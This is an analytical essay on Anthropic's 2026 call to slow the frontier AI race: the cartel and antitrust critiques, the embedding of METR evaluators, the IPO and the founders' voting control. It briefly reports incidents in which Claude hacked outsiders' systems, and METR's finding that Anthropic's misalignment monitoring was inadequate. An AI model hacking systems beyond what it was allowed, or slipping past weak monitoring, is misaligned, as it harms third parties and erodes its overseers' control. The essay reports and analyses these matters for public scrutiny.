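| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Congress had passed no antitrust exemption |
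| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek limits that authoritarian governments will also accept | The United States had set up a hotline with China for AI incidents |

Bringing in evaluators was the only step Anthropic promised to take by itself. Evaluators can report what a company does, but they do not slow the company down.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had built. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but President Trump did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry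 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and give the government a way to control the pace of frontier development. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. Hot Air also quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.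 The September essay had not offered any actual limit on Anthropic's own development.

### The cartel objection

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids cartels, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce or fix prices so that all of them earn more. In June, Felstead had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might also prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause for safety. Amodei recognised the problem in his essay and asked for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety.

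David Sacks answered the next day. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" without anyone's permission, and argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was widening. If so, they could slow down with little fear that a third company would overtake them. He also thought slowing down would benefit them. In the post that Townhall reproduced, he wrote that customers wanted predictable models and that a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to enormous compensation claims.

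Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", but the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors. Each company could follow his advice without legal risk only by slowing down on its own.

Amodei wrote in the essay that it would help, "for antitrust reasons", if the government mediated the companies' discussions. In the Townhall column that Claude mostly wrote, Erick Erickson concluded from this that Amodei knew the talks would otherwise be illegal. Erickson also noted that Amodei asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes. Liability costs grow with the damage, unlike the fixed cost of an audit.

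The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the economic case most fully. It argued that developers spend heavily on training because they fear falling behind, so a joint slowdown would let them cut that spending "without having to fear being overtaken by hungrier competitors". It compared the plan with a law that American railroads lobbied for, which required them to publish their rates. Published rates exposed any cartel member that secretly undercut the others, and embedded evaluators could similarly expose an AI company that secretly sped up.

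The magazine's description of the companies' finances fits OpenAI and Musk's xAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's losses were still growing, but Karpf noted that Anthropic had just completed two profitable quarters. Anthropic would still earn more if it could spend less, but it did not need a cartel to survive.

Writers on the left were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Two days after Amodei mentioned a waiver, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief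 said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs want triple damages, so they also have money at stake. Their complaint is about effects and does not allege that the companies' fears are fake, so they could win even if every executive sincerely feared catastrophe. But their case is difficult because publicly agreeing that everyone should slow down falls far short of agreeing on a speed.

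### Two firms that agree to spend less

Suppose two AI firms compete for customers who pay a total of 240 a year. Each spends 100 improving its model. The models are equally good, so each firm earns 120 and makes a profit of 20. If one firm cut its spending to 50, its model would fall behind, and it would earn 40 while its competitor earned 200.

| Spending | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
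| Both spend 100 | 20 | 20 |
| A spends 50, B spends 100 | −10 | 100 |
| Both spend 50 | 70 | 70 |

Neither firm will cut its spending alone. If both cut together, their models remain equal and each firm's profit rises from 20 to 70, while customers still pay 240 for models that improve more slowly. But each firm could then raise its profit from 70 to 100 by secretly breaking the agreement and spending 100 again, so both want an inspector.

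If the owners of both firms cared little about profit but feared that spending 100 would lead to a disaster, they would still want the same agreement, the same inspector and the same legal permission to talk. Neither firm could solve the problem by cutting its spending alone, because the other would take its customers and build the dangerous model anyway. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating.

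A firm's call for a joint slowdown is therefore not evidence of either motive. The American Conservative is right about how the plan could raise profits, and Amodei himself wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The terms of the agreement are better evidence, especially whether the firm also limits itself, whether newcomers can still compete, and who pays when something goes wrong.

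A purely selfish firm would avoid slowing down alone because it would lose profit. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore evidence that it is not purely selfish, but weak evidence. A company several months ahead of its competitors can lose six weeks and still lead, and it benefits from better security anyway. OpenAI has a similar claim, since Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced it to pause its own training.

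Open entry would gradually erase a cartel's benefit. If a third firm caught up and all three spent 50, each would earn 80 and make a profit of 30. A fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to 60 and its profit to 10, less than the original two made when they competed freely. Selfish firms would therefore want to keep newcomers out, while frightened firms could let them catch up and apply the limit only when a newcomer's model became as dangerous as their own.

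Anthropic has a good reply on this point. According to a statement from its side, which The Code reproduced, its preferred form of pacing would restrain the very best models and leave alone companies that are catching up. Anthropic also wants stricter government testing for frontier models than for weaker ones. A law that followed this description would narrow Anthropic's lead. The reply is less reassuring about open-weight models, because a developer that reached the frontier could hardly release its weights under a law that let the government block dangerous models.

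Erickson is right that keeping firms fully liable for damage would make a cartel less attractive, because a market leader would face claims from all over the world, while a start-up with few customers would rarely have much to pay. But a person who sincerely fears extinction might also leave liability out of an essay, because nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than any company owns. The omission would matter more if Anthropic proposed a law that protected the company from lawsuits once it passed a safety test.

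Whether the firms profit from the agreement also depends on what they do with the money they save. If each spent the 50 on safety research, its profit would stay at 20. Amodei promised to use the time for such work but set no minimum amount. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check whether it did the work.

### METR's ties and money

Amodei named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example of an evaluator that companies might let in. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending METR is independent" because he thought it had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

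METR does have ties to Anthropic. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano and Amodei had been colleagues at OpenAI and had both advised Open Philanthropy, and Christiano later served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. METR became a separate organisation in 2023, but its staff still come from the same small circle as Anthropic's founders.

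The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, but gives no amount or date. It also points to Holden Karnofsky's ties to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy did support the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it. The best-known large gift to METR since then came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which collects money from many wealthy donors.

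METR responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it refuses money from AI companies and their staff. It also says on its website that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to their models. Refusing money from staff has become important now that Anthropic's employees have fortunes to give away. But this rule would still allow gifts from outside investors such as Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz, so it only partly answers Sacks.

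METR also has interests that a ban on payments cannot remove. It needs the companies' permission to do its work, and may not get it again if it annoys them too much. If Congress required embedded evaluators, METR would gain influence and probably donations. Anthropic's other chosen evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a plainer conflict. It will receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years, according to The American Conservative. Yet Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of it.

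The terms of access took some negotiation. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the more generous terms that Anthropic announced for METR on October 15. Six METR employees got desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customers' data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could redact some narrow kinds of information, and METR could object publicly to the redactions.

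Amodei compared the arrangement with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that those supervisors are backed by penalties, while voluntary monitoring gives outsiders no comparable power. METR could report that Anthropic was behaving recklessly, but it could not fine the company or stop a training run. Amodei's November principles would partly fill this gap by giving the government power to block a model.

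### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had criticised Anthropic before it got desks at the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the text.

METR published another review on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. Anthropic had said that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's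 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version had also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR told investors that Anthropic was probably safe for now, but for a reason that would disappear as its models improved. A captured evaluator could easily have left out that reason. An unqualified endorsement would have been valuable to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

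On November 5, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

This finding embarrassed Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because investors may be pleased to learn that a company is progressing twice as fast. It also counts against the simplest version of the motive claim. If Anthropic were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to frighten lawmakers and attract investors, it would not have understated how quickly that power was growing.

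Readers could not check the estimate because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but a company protecting trade secrets would also give it. The public still has to trust METR on the most important points, though METR's criticism of Anthropic, its host, is better evidence of its honesty than its funding rules are.

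### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Some of the harshest criticism came from a former ally, Nathan Calvin, whose group, Encode, had sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic also supported. That autumn Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done that seemed to contradict its message. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange on his blog, thezvi.

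Four of Calvin's examples concern Anthropic's part in the AI race. The company had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and let Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Two others concern Anthropic's own rules. The latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic had also written a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which had no binding rules for models used only internally.

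Calvin's remaining examples concern what Anthropic told the government and the public. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers' systems were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, and later backed away from that position. After the companies reached an agreement with the White House on superintelligence, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also gave Congress a draft bill that would preempt significant parts of state law.

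The leaked draft bill is the most serious evidence for the capture argument. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and says it is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Calvin acknowledged that the draft contained good provisions, but thought it would make blocking a dangerous model extremely hard for the federal government and seemed meant to prevent states from doing so. Preempting state law was also the main aim of Leading the Future, the super PAC network whose opponents Anthropic had funded.

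A sincere company could prefer a single federal law because it would spare every developer from having to obey dozens of state laws. But if that law preempted state laws and gave the federal government only weak powers, nobody could stop Anthropic. This fits the history of the California bills, where companies gained more by weakening rules than by using them against start-ups. It also conflicts with Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that the government should be able to block releases.

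Amodei answered Calvin at length and thanked him for the scrutiny. He said the spending on chips, computing and research was ordinary business that began before his call to slow down. He defended the looser policies as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better.

His main defence was a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safer practice and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. In *Part 2*, he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

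If that is right, almost any investment that keeps Anthropic ahead is good for safety. The theory may be true, but it makes Amodei's conduct hard to judge, because a company that cared only about winning would buy the same chips and sign the same contracts. Choices that put Anthropic at a disadvantage are more useful for judging it, and Amodei listed several from the past year.

### Which choices were costly

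Before any of Amodei's examples counts as a costly signal, it needs a check for commercial advantages as well as costs.

| Choice | What it cost Anthropic | What Anthropic gained or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filters on dangerous biology | Customers in biomedical research, whom competitors try to win with looser filters | Less risk of liability and scandal |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Sales that its competitors could make | Better relations with Washington; less copying of its models |
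| Public dispute with the Department of War in February 2026 | A possible threat to the company's future | Reputation among staff and some customers |
| Holding Mythos-class models back from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Publicity, and time to find enough computing power |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Weaker Chinese competitors |
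| Supporting SB 53 | Hostility from the White House | A duty on competitors to do what Anthropic already did |
| Calling for government power to block models | Intense criticism | Influence over the future rules |

Anthropic's biology filters are the best example. They cost the company sales every day and annoy scientists who ask harmless questions, and Anthropic could loosen them without breaking any promise to the public. Amodei admits they block too much and says biologists joke about them. Fear of liability does not fully explain Anthropic's choice. Sacks would point out that a company could face ruinous lawsuits if its model helped someone make a weapon, but the other leading developers face the same risk and, by Amodei's account, chose looser filters.

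The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is also convincing. Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier developer to do this and, as far as he knows, is still the only one. The refusal shows that the company will give up revenue for its beliefs about national security, which are not quite the same as its beliefs about AI escaping human control. The company also took a large risk in its dispute with the Department of War over limits on the military use of Claude, but as evidence of its beliefs about catastrophe, the dispute has the same weakness.

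His other examples are less persuasive. Export controls on chips hurt Chinese developers more than they hurt Anthropic. SB 53 added little to what Anthropic was already doing, though Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. Holding back Mythos gave up some sales, but if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it gave up fewer than the dates suggest. Writing his essay on blocking models was easy compared with obeying such a rule, and the draft bill suggests that Anthropic was less keen on that power when it came to writing the law. Anthropic's long reports on the risks of its models, which he also mentioned, take work and give critics material, but they also help build its reputation for care.

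Mowshowitz accepts that the choices had substantial downsides. He believes other considerations forced the company to make several of them, and he does not think any was a scheme.

Calvin's examples should be judged the same way, because a contradiction is stronger evidence when the speaker had something to lose by being honest. The chips and contracts are weak evidence, since Anthropic never hid that it meant to stay at the frontier. They also fit badly with the cartel theory, which holds that the companies want to slow down so they can spend less.

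The letter to Congress supports the suspicion that Anthropic is self-interested but weakens the theory that it spreads fear for gain. It shows Anthropic playing down its own model's behaviour when that behaviour might have brought blame, although Amodei's essay warned against dismissing such incidents. A company that profits from alarm would have described them as a frightening escape.

The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is the strongest item on Calvin's list. A promise to stop alone if the risks became unacceptable is the kind of commitment that separates caution from a cartel, because keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. Amodei can answer that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, and in the example of the two firms he would be right about the lost customers. But that was equally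 true when Anthropic made the promise. Seven months after Anthropic dropped it, he was asking the government to help arrange a slowdown that all the companies would share.

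## Anthropic's stock market listing

Two months after Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to sell shares to the public. It priced them at $83 on November 18, 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and trading began the next day. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company sold 956.4 million shares and its seven co-founders sold 23.6 million of their own. These sales raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to $107.3 billion.

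At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and other shares it has promised but not yet issued. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the figure at about $1.1 trillion without them.

Each founder sold roughly $280 million of stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holdings at the end of September as 241 million to 245 million shares, including some stock options, so each kept a stake worth about $20 billion. KSL reports that many of the company's 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell. Critics who say that people from the safety movement have grown rich on AI are plainly right about Anthropic, but it is harder to say whether those people's warnings made them rich.

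### What the investors paid for

Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the warnings could help both companies appeal to investors before their listings. The article added that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a lawyer who compared the seven drafts of the company's prospectus. But it had promised to spend several times that amount on computing, so it had a reason to seek investors.

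Anthropic's sales were probably enough to attract investors. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months. The company lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Legal 500, although Business Today attributes the loss to the cost of computing. The notes Anthropic had sold to earlier investors rose in value as the company did, and accountants record that increase as a loss. Anthropic made an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter.

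A reputation for caution may have won some of those customers, but nobody can measure its effect. The prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic thought would sell shares. If fear attracts investors, the prospectus should have emphasized the dangers of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the document on his blog, thezvi, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down, making Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. About 80 of its 261 main pages cover risk factors, but US law requires such a list, and a long one protects a company from lawsuits.

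The document made much bolder claims about progress. In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. The first draft also included the claim of "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". The public version left that line out, and Legal 500 infers that officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, objected to it. Anthropic therefore promoted itself to investors mainly with claims about growth and speed.

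### How seven founders hold a majority

Shareholders usually have votes in proportion to the shares they own. Anthropic separates ownership from control by having five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and most investors | 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the total | No |
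| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's charitable fund | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |

Suppose shareholders cast 1,000 votes on an ordinary question, such as executives' pay. The Class F share counts for 501 votes and all the Class A shares for 499. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so their Class A shares add roughly 50 votes, for a total of about 551. If every share carried one vote, they would have about 100. The Class F percentage is fixed, so the founders would keep their 501 votes even if the company issued millions of new shares or they gave away most of their Class A shares.

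Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes, which leaves the decision to those shareholders.

Despite the founders' majority, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose most of the board. The Trust is meant to have five independent trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The directors supervise the chief executive, so the Trust could in principle restrain Amodei. But according to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff who have pledged the most have the most say in such a dispute.

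The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it will lapse once enough of them have left. The Trust will then hold the most power in the company.

### Protecting the mission or keeping power

Anthropic says its structure balances shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, published in 2024 before the listing, describes how the company wanted to develop AI without having to cut corners for profit. Its founders had seen how hard that was at OpenAI, where Amodei had written most of the charter. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no legal duty to increase profits, but Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, forced them to take him back within five days.

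Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. The Class F share does protect the company from outside investors, who could not outvote the founders if they wanted a model released before its safety tests were finished.

It gives much less protection from the founders and staff, who now own some of the most valuable shares in the world. If directors chosen by the Trust dismissed Amodei over safety, his co-founders and employees might be able to reverse the decision. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse Altman's dismissal without the formal means that Anthropic's founders and staff would have.

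The changes to the prospectus give critics some support. Legal 500 found no founders' share in the first version, which left control with the Trust. A later amendment added the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If the company had only wanted to protect its mission from the market, it could have given those votes to the Trust, whose members do not have $20 billion stakes.

But founders often want to keep control when they sell shares, including those who have no mission to save humanity. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta. The Class F share is also a poor way to get rich, because it carries no claim on profits and Legal 500 expects investors to factor such control into the price they pay. The share suggests that the founders want to run Anthropic and trust themselves to do it well, which could be true of sincere people and of ambitious ones.

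In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the listing could improve safety. Ordinary people will have a financial reason to demand protection from accidents, because their pensions will depend on a share price that an accident could destroy. She proposes rules like those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act made managers assess their companies' financial controls and made many companies have an outside auditor check them. Similar rules could make AI developers do the same for their safety controls.

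Zhang's proposal would work through the law. She also hopes that shareholders can hold managers to account, but this does not fit Anthropic well because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Shareholders might also object to a costly delay as strongly as to an accident. Pension savers who own Anthropic through an index fund would gain from a safety law that prevented a disaster, but they would also lose money if the law slowed the company's growth.

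### The money promised to charity

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Anthropic has also created a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares and promised to match employees' gifts of stock. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by TechCrunch, says the company matches long-serving employees' gifts three to one and newer employees' gifts one to one. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*.

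Unlike the table, the $156 billion estimate leaves out the founders and uses a share price of about $95, which Anthropic reached after the listing, rather than the offering price.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and decides what it pays for |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders can revoke them |
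| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Some employees may not follow through |
| Company matching | About $46 billion | It depends on the employees' gifts |

These promises total almost $250 billion, but very little of that money is certain to reach a charity. The matching programme is the firmest commitment, because Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before September 30. Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their stock until spring 2027, and its price may be very different by then.

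The public benefit fund binds Anthropic less than its name suggests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund is a company Anthropic wholly owns, so putting shares into it does not give them to anyone else. The board can add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half, starting at $124.50 a share, but is not required to. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it did not say who would run it or when it would start paying out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The first specific commitment is $200 million to study and address AI's effect on workers, about 0.3% of the fund's value.

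In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces, Amodei counted the fund among the costly choices. It will be costly if the shares go to people outside the company, because every other shareholder will then own a smaller part of Anthropic. So far, Anthropic has gained some goodwill and kept control of the shares.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Employees and institutions told TechCrunch that much of the staff's money would probably go to safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, but effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and by Longterm Wiki's estimate about 4% of that was for AI safety. If the same share of the employees' gifts and the company's matching shares went to AI safety, safety groups would get about $2.6 billion,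 not counting any money from the founders or the fund. That is nearly five times the estimated total from all outside donors over the past decade.

### Critics who depend on the share price

A nonprofit that tests AI models might spend $10 million a year, with $6 million coming from donors at Anthropic who give it the same number of shares every year. If the share price halved, the nonprofit would lose $3 million a year and might have to dismiss almost a third of its staff. Its director would therefore have a reason to hesitate before publishing a finding that might alarm investors or supporting a law that would cut Anthropic's sales, even if the donors never threatened anyone or asked to see a draft.

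This would be a stronger form of the selection claim than the one critics made about Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz could fund his grants from his Facebook fortune, whatever happened to Anthropic. According to KSL, he and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removes their own financial interest in the company, but any group that hopes for a grant from the money still has one.

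Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares as soon as they are allowed to. Many will use donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor recommends a recipient. Once the fund sells the shares, a fall in their price no longer reduces the gift. The recipient may still worry about offending a donor who works at Anthropic, so some groups will have to refuse the money, as METR does.

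The donors might also want their money to go to Anthropic's critics. People who gave up other jobs to work on AI safety may worry more than anyone about their employer, and Jaan Tallinn's grants have supported groups that attacked the company. But those groups received the money before most of the staff could give, so it is not yet clear whether a charity would publish something damaging about Anthropic after receiving a large gift from Anthropic staff.

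### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On the day Anthropic set its price, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National counted at least 80 signatories that day, and there were soon more than 1,000. They included Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, and two Nobel laureates, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the economist Oliver Hart. Hart won his prize for work on contracts, including who should control a company when a contract does not settle the matter, so his expertise is relevant to the Class F share.

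Some signatories had commercial ties of their own. Mint names Thomas Wolf and Igor Babuschkin. Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Claude, and Babuschkin co-founded xAI. These ties are a reason to check the signatories' accusations, and readers can do so for most of them.

The statement makes three main accusations. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it, which the company's filing supports. The second is that it lobbied for rules that served its interests. Mint reports that the Center accuses it of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic did press for a weaker SB 1047 in California, but a weaker law would not help it shut out competitors.

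The third accusation is that Anthropic weakened its own safety promises. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains the most important one. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk unless it had the required protections. Keeping this promise might have meant stopping while its competitors carried on. This is the promise on Calvin's list that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that a company cannot convincingly call itself safe while it weakens its earlier promises.

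The dropped promise also makes the founders' voting majority harder to defend. They made that majority permanent so that shareholders could not force the company to abandon its mission, but Anthropic had already given up the promise most likely to need that protection. Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus, which, according to thezvi, accepts outside evaluators but says that any wider slowdown has to cover the whole industry.

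Anthropic could still lose customers to competitors, whatever its voting structure. But the founders could now accept that loss and hold back a model they thought was too dangerous, because no shareholder could remove them for it. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model that its own staff consider unsafe, its leaders will not be able to blame investors.

The statement counts against the view that the safety movement works for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. Three years later, on the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the most valuable of any AI developer, it told the public not to trust the company. An organisation that wanted to protect Anthropic's value would have delayed the warning or said nothing.

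The timing does not disprove the effect claim, because a group can attack a company after years of helping it. The Center itself wrote in its newsletter that Anthropic still has a "halo effect" among safety groups, which have criticised it relatively little. The statement also did no obvious damage. Investors had already asked for almost seven times as many shares as were available, and the price rose after the listing. Some critics would add that accusing a company of being close to building superintelligence is good publicity, but if praise, silence and attack all count as help, nothing the safety movement did could show that the charge is wrong.

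### What explains the concentration of the industry

The AI Now Institute, whose chief AI scientist questioned Anthropic's claims about Mythos, examined corporate power more broadly in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The report argues that talk of AGI, both hopeful and fearful, helps the industry by making its expansion seem inevitable and its present failures seem unimportant. It also attributes corporate power to a few large companies' ownership of the cloud computing that AI developers need, huge stores of data, and the products through which most people use AI. A start-up that builds a better model may still have to pay those companies to run it.

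AI Now campaigns against this concentration, so it has a reason to make it look severe, but Anthropic's filings support its claim about computing. The company has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud services, whether or not it uses them. Together the contracts are worth more than twice what Anthropic raised in the listing. All three suppliers have also invested in Anthropic, so they profit further if its models succeed.

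thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Business Today gives more than $450 billion by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045. Over $70 billion of the total is due in the next 12 months. To match Anthropic, a newcomer would need investors willing to risk money on that scale before it had many customers. No law imposes this barrier, which is far higher than anything in SB 53.

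Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, about 16 times what outside donors are thought to have given to AI safety in a decade. Early AI safety funding helped Anthropic start, but it could not have paid for a month of the company's current computing.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also became very large companies, though their leaders dismissed the danger of AI. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, listed in June at $1.77 trillion, a higher valuation than Anthropic's. SpaceX is a less useful comparison because Musk has warned about AI for years and much of the company's value comes from rockets and satellites.

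Advocacy could still help large companies by drawing attention away from the data centres that give them their advantage. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' warnings had again pushed present dangers, such as the military use of AI, down the agenda. Voters do not seem to have been distracted from data centres, despite a year of warnings about extinction. Zhang observes that Americans overwhelmingly backed limits on building data centres in the November elections but have not united behind demands for AI safety laws.

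Few companies can compete at the frontier of AI because computing costs so much. Fear of AI helps explain which companies do, and why seven people who left OpenAI over safety now control one of them. That fear may even have left the industry less concentrated than it would otherwise have been, because it led to another frontier developer.
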